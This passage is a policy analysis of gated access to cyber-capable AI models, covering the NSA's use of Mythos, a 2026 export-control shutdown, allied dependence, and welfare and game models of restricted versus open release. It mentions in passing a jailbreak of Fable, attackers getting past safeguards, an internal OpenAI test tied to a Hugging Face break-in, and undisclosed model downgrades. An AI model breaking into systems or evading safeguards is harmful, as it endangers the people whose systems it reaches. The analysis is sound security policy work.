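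Hardware has also shaped access. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* summarises a New York Times report that the intelligence agencies lacked enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Mythos also runs on older chips, which supposedly made it the only quick option for the NSA's classified networks. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved the arrangement. The contract, then nearing completion, barred the NSA from using the model to process Americans' data, and the White House wanted it to be a template for other companies.

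### Senator Warner's account

On 11 June Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate banking hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command.

Two anonymous officials gave milder versions. One told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours, though this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (KIRO 7, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The other told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was a red-team exercise, an authorised test attack (Defense One, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026).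 The NSA declined to comment.

The officials' version is more plausible, because models find many more flaws than they can turn into successful attacks. It is also unclear how much access the testers gave Mythos at the start. Agencies normally keep classified networks separate from the internet, so an outside attacker would first have to reach them. Still, serious weaknesses in these networks would help a hostile intelligence service that had already recruited an insider.

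Later that month, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders told the government in a letter that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They were arguing against export controls on the models and did not address Warner's claim directly. But if they are right, the NSA's testers might have found many of the same weaknesses with a model that anyone could buy.

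### The June order

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted users.

On 12 June Amazon told senior White House officials about a jailbreak in Fable, according to the Stimson Center. The Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic the same day. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the letter required a licence before Anthropic could provide the Fable or Mythos models to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned both new models off for everyone. It said the security concern did not justify the government's action.

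Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised two earlier presidents, thinks the administration's real goal was a complete shutdown. He told Scientific American, in *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*, that the government had used export controls to block Americans as well. He infers this goal from the result, and the administration may not have foreseen how Anthropic would comply.

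Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported on 16 June that the shutdown had frustrated companies that had been using the models. Although the order behind it was aimed at foreigners, the shutdown also interrupted work at the NSA. On 19 June some of the agency's analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5, but the NSA may have kept earlier versions under older arrangements. The official who spoke to The Economist's editor said the agency's red teams lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing.

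Access came back in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Apart from these, only approved American institutions could have the model. On 1 July, 19 days after the order, Fable 5 became available internationally again with tighter safeguards.

Legal commentators said the United States had never before enforced export controls against access to a running AI model. Earlier controls covered chips and, briefly and only on paper, model weights. Foreigners' remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export. After June, a foreign government that relied on an American model for its defences knew that the US government could cut off its access within days by sending the developer a letter, probably without compensation. The French president warned that European governments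 could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

### Whether allies need a model of their own

Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey in England, argue from this episode that allied countries need some AI capability they control. They argue that leading models are becoming important for national cyber defence, that Washington has shown it can withdraw them, and that attackers will get similar capabilities anyway. A country could then face attackers with nearly the best AI while its own defenders lack access to leading models. However, they think it is unrealistic for most countries to train leading models themselves.

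The argument is weakest on how much defenders would lose. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that most successful intrusions still depend on basic security failings, so the danger lies mainly in the future. Defenders also find flaws faster than they fix them. Suppose a model finds 100 serious flaws a week in a country's public software, and its programmers can fix 30. After ten weeks they have 700 left to fix, enough for another 23 weeks, so a 19-day shutdown would barely slow them down. It would do more harm to a team using the model to respond to an attack on the day the shutdown began. A government might also withdraw a model during a diplomatic crisis, when the other country's defenders need it most.

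Training a leading model of their own, the most ambitious remedy, is too expensive for nearly all governments that are shut out. The cost of the final training run for such a model has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend a run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs roughly as much electricity as a small city. The European Union hopes to help fund four or five data centres of about that size. The American developer SpaceXAI already has some 550,000 chips at one site.

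Wealthy countries can also remain dependent on foreign suppliers. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but it still relies on American chips and has accepted limits on its cooperation with China. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in one index involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. A country that builds its own data centre may therefore replace its dependence on an American model with dependence on American hardware.

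Matching an existing model gets cheaper over time because better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a model costs $300 million to train today, a country with $50 million to spend could train an equally capable one in about 21 months, or somewhat sooner with better chips. But open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months at hacking, so for most countries, downloading a model is faster and far cheaper than building one.

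Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for the options within reach.

| What a country could control | Approximate cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres that run open or licensed models for the government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of a foreign model |
| Open models adapted to its languages and needs | Less than $10 million each | Neglect by foreign developers |
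| Experts who can test and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use what is available |
| Laws on data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data |

A small trial would cost less. Renting enough chips to run one copy of Kimi K3 would cost about $1.7 million a year at $3 per chip per hour. That copy could not serve a whole government, and a foreign provider could cut off the rented chips as well.

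K3.1 Pro, released since Woodward and Rogoyski wrote in August, gives countries a better fallback than Kimi K3. It may still be worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, but a defender who only needs to review code or investigate a break-in can often manage with a weaker model.

The United States could interfere with this fallback too. In July it was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. A letter on behalf of 179 founders and companies opposed broad restrictions, and a coalition that included Microsoft and Nvidia argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products compete with open models, were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own lawful copies of the weights, and machines to run them, in case a download site or hosting company has to stop offering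 a model.

Satellite navigation shows why allies may want more than a fallback. The United States kept the ability to deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis, and its European allies built their own system, Galileo. But a navigation satellite works for many years, while a leading AI model can fall behind within months, so a European model equal to Mythos would need an expensive successor almost immediately.

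A guarantee of access would cost much less than building a European equivalent of Mythos. The United States has reasons to offer one, because attackers can reach American companies through weaker partners abroad. Swire points out that the failure of major European banks would hurt the United States. American developers also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. But these interests did not prevent the June order, and a guarantee may come with conditions like those the Emirates accepted, so a sensible ally would want a tested open model as well as a guarantee.

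### National advantage and concentrated power

Some American officials see the NSA's access as a legitimate advantage over rivals. One who had recently left a senior post told reporters that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". Chinese and Russian services already use AI to hack and would probably continue even if the NSA stopped. Officials in Washington think China may be about six months behind in developing the most powerful models, according to Antipov. Even a lead that short could be valuable, because a service that gets into a well-guarded network during those six months may be able to stay there for years.

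That reasoning supports American use of the model and attempts to keep it from hostile governments. It does not justify cutting off a British hospital or a German bank, whose defenders would be fixing software that Americans also use. However, each ally given access could leak the model, and may use it to fix flaws that the NSA was exploiting. The NSA benefits when those flaws stay secret, but allied companies bear part of the risk of leaving them unfixed.

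The Stimson Center objects that restriction concentrates power in a few AI companies and US agencies. Its example, the release of Fable 5, shows that a company that controls access can also quietly decide what quality of answer people get. Anthropic did not at first tell users when its distillation safeguards switched them to an older model, though it did tell them about switches in other restricted fields. After researchers complained, it apologised and, on 11 June, made the distillation switches visible too.

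The think tank also worries that the government could use safety measures to punish companies that defy it. The suspicion is understandable, because the June order came a few months after Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense. But Amazon's warning gave the White House a security reason to act, and the timing alone does not show which motive mattered more. The motive is harder to judge because there were no clear published criteria for such orders in June.

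Stimson's preferred remedy includes support for open models, which would give researchers and small countries more independence but would also give ransomware gangs a model that nobody can withdraw. Wider vetted access spreads power less, since the developers and the government can still revoke it, but it keeps some control over misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved toward wider vetted access since April. Woodward and Rogoyski note reports that leading developers have also moved the other way, by accepting the government's right to approve customers for their most advanced systems.

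Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases. Gated release does little to limit such uses, because it reduces the number of people who have a model without setting rules for what they do with it. Anthropic can monitor ordinary accounts for misuse, but it probably sees much less of what happens on a classified network. The effectiveness of the reported ban on processing Americans' data therefore depends on oversight inside the government.

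Companies can also take risks out of public view, as OpenAI did in the internal test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators pay too much attention to how developers release models and too little to how they run and contain them.

The NSA's role in testing makes oversight harder. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the agency had a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme and that its deputy director had not said which companies were participating. The agency has the expertise to judge whether a model can hack, but it also has an interest in obtaining the models that hack best, so another body should probably check how it uses them.

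### What excluded rivals do

A government that cannot get a restricted model can try to build its own, copy the restricted one or use a model someone else has published. Which of these it can do depends heavily on its resources. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for leading models and produced the 50 highest-ranked models in one index. Russia, Iran and North Korea are therefore unlikely to build an equivalent of Mythos soon.

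China can build its own model, though its supply of advanced chips is a weakness. Its developers have also copied answers from public American models on a large scale, but no known campaign reached Mythos. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which lets foreign governments and companies run capable models without Washington's permission. They did this before Anthropic withheld anything, so gated release did not cause the practice, though it may have made the published models more attractive. Woodward told Scientific American that he feared the June order would put people off American suppliers and let Chinese companies capture the market. The Stimson Center likewise expects some countries to turn to China. Both are predictions, and neither source gives a count of governments that have switched.

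American rules have limited power over this exchange. Antipov writes that the new US security review applies to closed frontier models and leaves out open ones, including China's. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption, but the methods spread through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 it had largely given up. Published model weights spread just as easily. But reproducing a new leading model takes a large data centre as well as knowledge, so restrictions on the best closed models can last longer than those on encryption did.

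China could also stop sharing its models, for example through its commerce ministry's proposed approval system. Analysts cited by Woodward and Rogoyski think Beijing could restrict future models if Chinese ones were used to attack Chinese interests. Allies that had counted on Chinese models in case Washington restricted access to American ones would then lose access to new versions. So would Iran and North Korea, which a Chinese decision to stop publishing weights could affect more than any American restriction.

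## A model that weighs the effects of restriction

A developer that keeps an AI model from a ransomware gang usually keeps it from some hospitals too. Judging whether the restriction is worthwhile requires measuring both effects on the same scale. Commey, whose formula for the defenders' head start appeared earlier, does this with a welfare model, a set of equations that adds up the benefits and harms of each way of releasing an AI model.

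### Three groups and four policies

The welfare model has three groups: capable attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders. Capable attackers, such as state services and organised criminals, have the means to look for a substitute when they cannot get the restricted AI model. Defenders include many separate organisations and software maintainers.

The developer already has a powerful AI model and chooses one of four policies.

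| Policy | Who gets the AI model |
|---|---|
| Control | Users of a service that the developer runs and can shut off |
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders at once, everyone later |
| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone at once, with safeguards that skilled users can remove |
| Unrestricted open weights | Everyone at once, with minimal safeguards |

Commey scores each policy by its effect on society as a whole, which may differ from its effect on the developer's profits. The score is the yearly benefits minus the yearly harm, added up over future years. Commey then subtracts a one-time amount for irreversible losses, mainly because nobody can recall published weights.

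### Who waits longer under control

When access is controlled, capable attackers and defenders each find a substitute at a random time. As in the head-start formula, a rate of λ means an average wait of 1/λ years. The chance that a group is still waiting after *t* years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Commey's illustrative rates are again 0.95 for capable attackers and 0.70 for defenders, who wait about 17 months on average.

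If an attacker has several independent routes to a substitute, the total rate is the sum of the rates for each route. For example, rates of 0.5 for open-weight releases, 0.3 for access through resellers and 0.15 for theft give a total of 0.95.

The welfare model also discounts the future at a rate ρ, so a year of access that starts *t* years from now counts for e^(−ρt) as much as one that starts today. With ρ at 0.35, a delay of one year reduces the weight to 70 percent. Permanent access from today is then worth 1/ρ, or about 2.86 discounted years.

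A group that has to wait gets only part of this. One way to calculate the part is to imagine that the world could end at any moment, at rate ρ. The chance that the world lasts until time *t* is then e^(−ρt), exactly the weight that discounting gives. The group's share of the 2.86 years is the chance that its substitute arrives before the end. In a race between two such random events, each wins in proportion to its rate, so the chance is λ/(λ + ρ). Multiplying the two parts gives the discounted time with the capability:

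λ/(λ + ρ) × 1/ρ

For capable attackers, this time with the capability is 0.95/1.30 × 2.86, or about 2.09 years. For defenders, it is 0.70/1.05 × 2.86, or about 1.90 years. The time always rises with the rate λ, so control gives capable attackers more time than defenders if and only if the attackers' λ is higher.

With these numbers, control takes away 27 percent of the capable attackers' discounted time with access and 33 percent of the defenders'. Control could still be worthwhile, because a year of access may let capable attackers do more harm than it lets defenders do good. These figures do not yet include opportunistic attackers.

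### How much release adds for each group

A policymaker may care more about a particular date, such as a year from now. Without release, a group has found a substitute by time *t* with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Immediate release raises this to 1. If the capability is worth *q* to the group, release therefore adds:

q × e^(−λt)

Commey sets *q* at 1.10 for capable attackers and 0.95 for defenders.

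| Time after release | Added for capable attackers | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 6 months | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 1 year | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 2 years | 0.16 | 0.23 |

For about the first seven months, release adds more for attackers than for defenders, because attackers get more use out of the capability. After a year, it has added more for defenders, because more of the attackers would have found a substitute anyway. Someone worried about the next few months could therefore reach a different conclusion from someone planning for the next two years.

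A large enough difference in how useful a capability is to attackers and defenders can outweigh a large difference in how fast they find substitutes. In one of Commey's counterexamples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (a rate of 2 compared with 0.5), but the capability is five times as useful to the attackers. After a year, release adds 0.68 for the attackers and 0.61 for the defenders.

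If opportunistic attackers have no substitute, their rate is close to zero. Since e^0 is 1, release then adds nearly the full *q* for them, whatever the date. In that case, restriction delays them more than any other group.

This welfare model uses a single rate for state services and ransomware gangs, which hides a difference that matters for gated release. The example below uses separate, invented waits for the two groups and assumes the capability is equally useful to everyone (*q* = 1).

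| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Added by release after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Strong state service | 3 months | 0.14 |
| Ransomware gang | 9 months | 0.51 |
| Small hospital | 12 months | 0.61 |
| Opportunistic attacker | 5 years | 0.90 |

An average of the first two rows would make restriction look too effective against the state service and too weak against the gang.

The idea behind these formulas predates current AI models. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. They argued that it depends on whether each side would have got the knowledge anyway and whether it could use it. Publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. In cybersecurity, that would once have meant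 mid-level groups. The zone includes less skilled attackers when the knowledge is easy to apply, as with a ready-made exploit, and AI agents widen it in the same way.

Shevlane and Dafoe also warned against looking only at the most capable attackers. A state may be able to reproduce a piece of research, but many other attackers cannot. Their warning is a good reply to the argument that restriction is pointless because China will have an equivalent soon.

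Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with Commey about rival developers, however. Commey counts a competitor's release as another way to get a substitute, which weakens the case for restriction. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the possibility that someone else will publish, and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. Otherwise every developer could use the others as an excuse. Their rule makes sense for developers who can influence one another, but it is less helpful to an American company that cannot stop a Chinese one from publishing its weights.

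### When release beats control

Control does not prevent the attacks that capable attackers would carry out with a substitute. The faster they find substitutes, the smaller the advantage of control. In a simplified version of the welfare model, where harm rises linearly with attackers' capability, Commey derives the rate at which this advantage disappears.

Let *H* be the total discounted harm that capable attackers would do if they had the capability from today. Under control, a share λ/(λ + ρ) of this harm happens anyway. Let *G* be the score of release minus the score of control if these attackers could never find a substitute. For any other rate, the difference between the scores is:

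G + H × λ/(λ + ρ)

Release is better when this quantity is positive. If *G* is negative but smaller in size than *H*, there is exactly one threshold rate, ρθ/(1 − θ), where θ = −*G*/*H*. The next table uses invented values of *G*, with *H* = 10 and ρ = 0.35.

| *G* | Threshold rate | Attackers' average wait at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | None, release is always better | |
| −5 | 0.35 | 2.9 years |
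| −8 | 1.4 | 8.6 months |
| −9.5 | 6.65 | 1.8 months |
| −12 | None, control is always better | |

In the last row, release does so much harm in other ways that control is better even if every capable attacker already has a substitute. That harm could come from heavy opportunistic misuse or from being unable to recall the weights. In the first row, release has such large benefits that it is better even if capable attackers would never have found a substitute. The argument that attackers will get the capability anyway is therefore incomplete without an estimate of these other harms and benefits.

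The threshold falls when many independent defenders add protection that a few selected ones cannot, for example because each maintains different software. Release is then the better choice even against slower attackers.

Commey also considers a state that already has an adequate substitute. Restriction does not affect that state's capability, but it may still deprive defenders of a useful tool. With Commey's illustrative values, releasing open weights with safeguards would add about 0.21 units of opportunistic misuse a year. The model also counts a one-time loss because release is irreversible, equivalent to another 0.13 units a year. Leaving aside other benefits, release is better only if it helps defenders prevent more than 0.34 units of harm a year, roughly half of the opportunistic misuse expected from unrestricted weights.

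This argument applies only to capabilities the state already has. A state service whose AI model can move through a network but cannot write a browser exploit still loses something when a developer withholds a stronger model. The argument also doesn't apply to a ransomware gang that has no substitute yet.

### The four policies compared

In the full comparison, Commey assumes that harm grows more than proportionally with the gap between attackers and defenders. Putting the illustrative values into the formulas shows where the harm comes from when access is controlled.

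| Who has the capability | Share of discounted time | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 18% | 0.46 |
| Capable attackers only | 16% | 1.24 |
| Defenders only | 9% | 0.12 |
| Both sides | 57% | 0.49 |

Capable attackers are the only ones with the capability for just 16 percent of the discounted time, but about 35 percent of the harm from the contest between attackers and defenders occurs in that period. Preventing them from being the only ones with the capability matters more than keeping it from everyone.

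With these values, the defender-first window scores best, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights, but the margin is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. The window's best length is 1.72 years, but this is not a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allows.

Commey then tested 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, spread evenly over a range for each input. The inputs include the rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the strength of the safeguards. The last column of the table shows how often each policy scored best. The middle column leaves out the extra benefits that Commey assigns to wider release, such as privacy, competition and local control.

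| Policy | Score with illustrative values | Score without extra benefits | Best in the 2,048 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.11 | −1.85 | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | −1.07 | −1.57 | 31.3% |
| Control | −1.46 | −1.46 | 18.3% |
| Unrestricted open weights | −1.96 | −2.87 | 6.8% |

Without the extra benefits, control moves from third place to first. These benefits may well be real, but most have little to do with whether an attack succeeds. The first column is therefore not evidence against restriction if the only question is how restriction affects security.

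Opportunistic misuse had the largest effect on how well control performed. Control was best in 2.5 percent of the combinations in the quarter with the least misuse and 38.2 percent in the quarter with the most. How quickly capable attackers find substitutes, relative to defenders, mattered less. Control was best in 25.3 percent of the combinations with the slowest attackers and 12.9 percent of those with the fastest. In this welfare model, the case for control depends more on novices and other opportunists than on states.

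The last column gives the percentage of combinations in which each policy was best. A policy that was best in 43.6 percent of them does not have a 43.6 percent chance of being right, because nobody knows whether the combinations are equally likely. The percentages also depend on the ranges Commey chose. Control was best in 7.7 percent of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3 percent with wider ones. Many of the margins were also small. The defender-first window was best in 642 combinations, but in 118 of them it led by less than 0.01.

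A separate test added a delay between getting the weights and using them effectively. Immediate safeguarded release beat the defender-first window only if defenders started using the model effectively sooner than capable attackers did. Publishing the weights to everyone on the same day therefore does not ensure that defenders and attackers can use them effectively at the same time.

### What the welfare model leaves out

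Commey's rates are assumptions. The lags AISI measured cannot replace them, because some attackers get a substitute sooner than those lags imply and others cannot run an open model. Commey lists several other quantities that nobody has measured, including how many attackers would act only after a public release and how often safeguards block legitimate defensive work.

The welfare model also treats attackers' and defenders' waits as independent. In practice, a new open-weight model reaches both on the same day. Suppose this shared route has a rate of 0.60, and private routes add 0.35 for attackers and 0.10 for defenders. The totals are still 0.95 and 0.70, but capable attackers have the capability while defenders lack it for 8 percent of the discounted time instead of 16. Control's score improves only a little, from −1.46 to −1.37.

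Another simplification makes control look more effective. The model assumes that opportunistic misuse under control stays at 4 percent of its unrestricted level forever, as if opportunists never got a substitute. But they can also use open models, especially through hosting companies. If they waited a year on average for a substitute, control would prevent only 26 percent of their discounted use (0.35/1.35), not 96 percent.

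The most important gap in Commey's model is that "control" covers both a gated release to vetted users and a service that anyone can use with safeguards, though developers often have to choose between the two. Offering Fable to the public has very different effects from offering only Mythos to selected partners. Public access lets in a small hospital that would never have applied for vetting, as well as attackers who try to get past the safeguards. Commey's defender-first window, which ends with published weights, doesn't describe Anthropic's policy either.

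The same formulas give a rough score for a public service with safeguards. Suppose capable attackers get past the safeguards immediately, the safeguards deter opportunists and hinder defenders as much as they do with open weights, and defenders benefit as widely. The developer can still withdraw the AI model, so no penalty for irreversible release applies. The service scores −0.73, well above all four policies, if it offers all the extra benefits of safeguarded open weights, and −1.47, about the same as control, if it offers none. It ranks first if it offers slightly more than half of those benefits. Leaving this option out could therefore change which policy looks best.

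Developers may not choose the policy that scores highest for society. Commey points out that a company may restrict access too much because it earns money from a service it controls but does not bear the losses from attacks that excluded defenders fail to prevent. A company that publishes weights to win customers from a rival may restrict too little, because the victims of misuse bear the losses.

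### Whether a shared improvement helps attackers or defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same decision as a game. A developer decides how long defenders have a new AI model before attackers get it. The two sides then race, week by week, to fix or exploit the same flaws. Attackers have to find a flaw and write an exploit, while defenders have to find the flaw, then write, test and release a fix. Users then take about nine weeks to install the fix.

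Five simulated experts, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, estimated each side's weekly chance of completing each step with different AI models. The average time for a step, in weeks, is one divided by its weekly chance. Adding the step times for a single flaw gives these averages, which exclude the effect of anything attackers could learn from the fix.

| Defenders' AI model | Attackers' AI model | Weeks until a fix is released | Weeks until an exploit is ready |
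|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 35 | 39 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 13 | 12 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10 | 7 |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 10 | 12 |

When both sides get Mythos Preview, both work faster, but attackers finish the exploit before defenders release the fix. When only defenders have it, they release the fix about two weeks before the exploit is ready, though many users will not have installed it by then. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders' welfare depends on the gap between the two sides' AI models, not on how good the models are. Early access for defenders was the best policy in 80 to 95 percent of their simulations, depending on which AI models they compared.

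For Mythos Preview, with two flaws at stake, the best window was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. The length depends partly on an assumed penalty for delay, which the researchers chose from the range where the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. More importantly, attackers in this game cannot find a substitute, so they stay one generation behind until the developer lets them catch up. Commey's welfare model allows for substitutes, so it gives a better idea of how much a window helps against a state service. But Landolt and colleagues show more clearly why a short period with a better AI model can help defenders at all.

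An earlier theory suggests that an improvement shared by attackers and defenders may eventually favour defenders. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) includes a simple model of attacks through undiscovered software flaws. In this model, growing investment by both sides helps attackers when investment starts low and defenders when it starts high.

Suppose, for example, that a program has five serious flaws. Attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with the same probability, and defenders immediately fix every flaw they find. Attackers succeed if they find at least one flaw that defenders missed.

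| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attackers' chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 76% |
| 90% | 38% |
| 99% | 5% |

At first, better tools mainly help attackers find flaws to exploit. As the tools improve further, defenders find nearly every flaw, leaving attackers little to exploit. If this describes cybersecurity, restriction is most useful in the middle of the table, and developers could relax it once AI models find almost every flaw.

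The improvement at the bottom of the table depends on fixing flaws as well as finding them. In the last row, attackers succeed 97 percent of the time if defenders fix only half of the flaws they find before an attack. Maintainers of open-source software have so far released fixes for far fewer than half of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them, so better AI models may keep helping attackers exploit that software for some time.

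### What experts expect AI to add

The usefulness values in Commey's formulas should ideally come from estimates of uplift for each kind of attacker. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an early set of estimates in January 2024. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* rated the uplift expected over two years as minimal, moderate, "uplift" or significant, in ascending order.

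| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, spyware vendors, organised crime | Less-skilled criminals and activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate |
| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |

The least skilled attackers had the most to gain in the first two rows, though from a low starting point. NCSC still thought strong states were best placed to use AI in advanced operations because they had the experts and the data. In May 2025, NCSC again expected only highly capable states to get the full benefit in the near term, while most other groups would adapt commercial and open-source AI models. The ratings for lateral movement are now out of date because AI agents can move through simulated networks on their own.

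Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind also emphasised weaker attackers in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They argued that AI is dangerous mainly because it reduces the cost or difficulty of stages of an attack that had been too expensive or difficult for these attackers. The researchers did not estimate how much each kind of attacker would gain.

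The most detailed estimates come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation SaferAI. It models nine scenarios, from amateurs who send phishing emails to top state services that spy on governments. To estimate yearly damage in each scenario, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. It then estimates how the AI models of late 2025 would change each number.

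Expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. It fell for top-level espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. AI did not consistently favour either weak or strong attackers. In the ransomware scenarios, AI led to many more successful attacks on small companies but only slightly more on large ones, which fits the idea that cheaper attacks mainly endanger smaller victims.

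The estimated falls are doubtful. Responses from experts simulated with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But the simulated estimates also had narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI, which lowered the averages even where the responses predicted little change. A state service can stop using a tool it finds unhelpful, so a large loss is hard to believe.

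Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They expected a much larger increase in damage than the simulated experts did, and the difference could exceed a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They also kept defences constant, so their results describe what attackers gain before anyone responds.

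Records of real attacks may not show the effects of restriction soon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that incident reports rarely show whether a change in attacks is due to AI or to something unrelated. Commey recommends that developers keep records from the start of each release, including who got access, how long fixes took to reach users and when substitutes appeared. Developers could compare these records across releases to estimate the rates that Commey had to assume.
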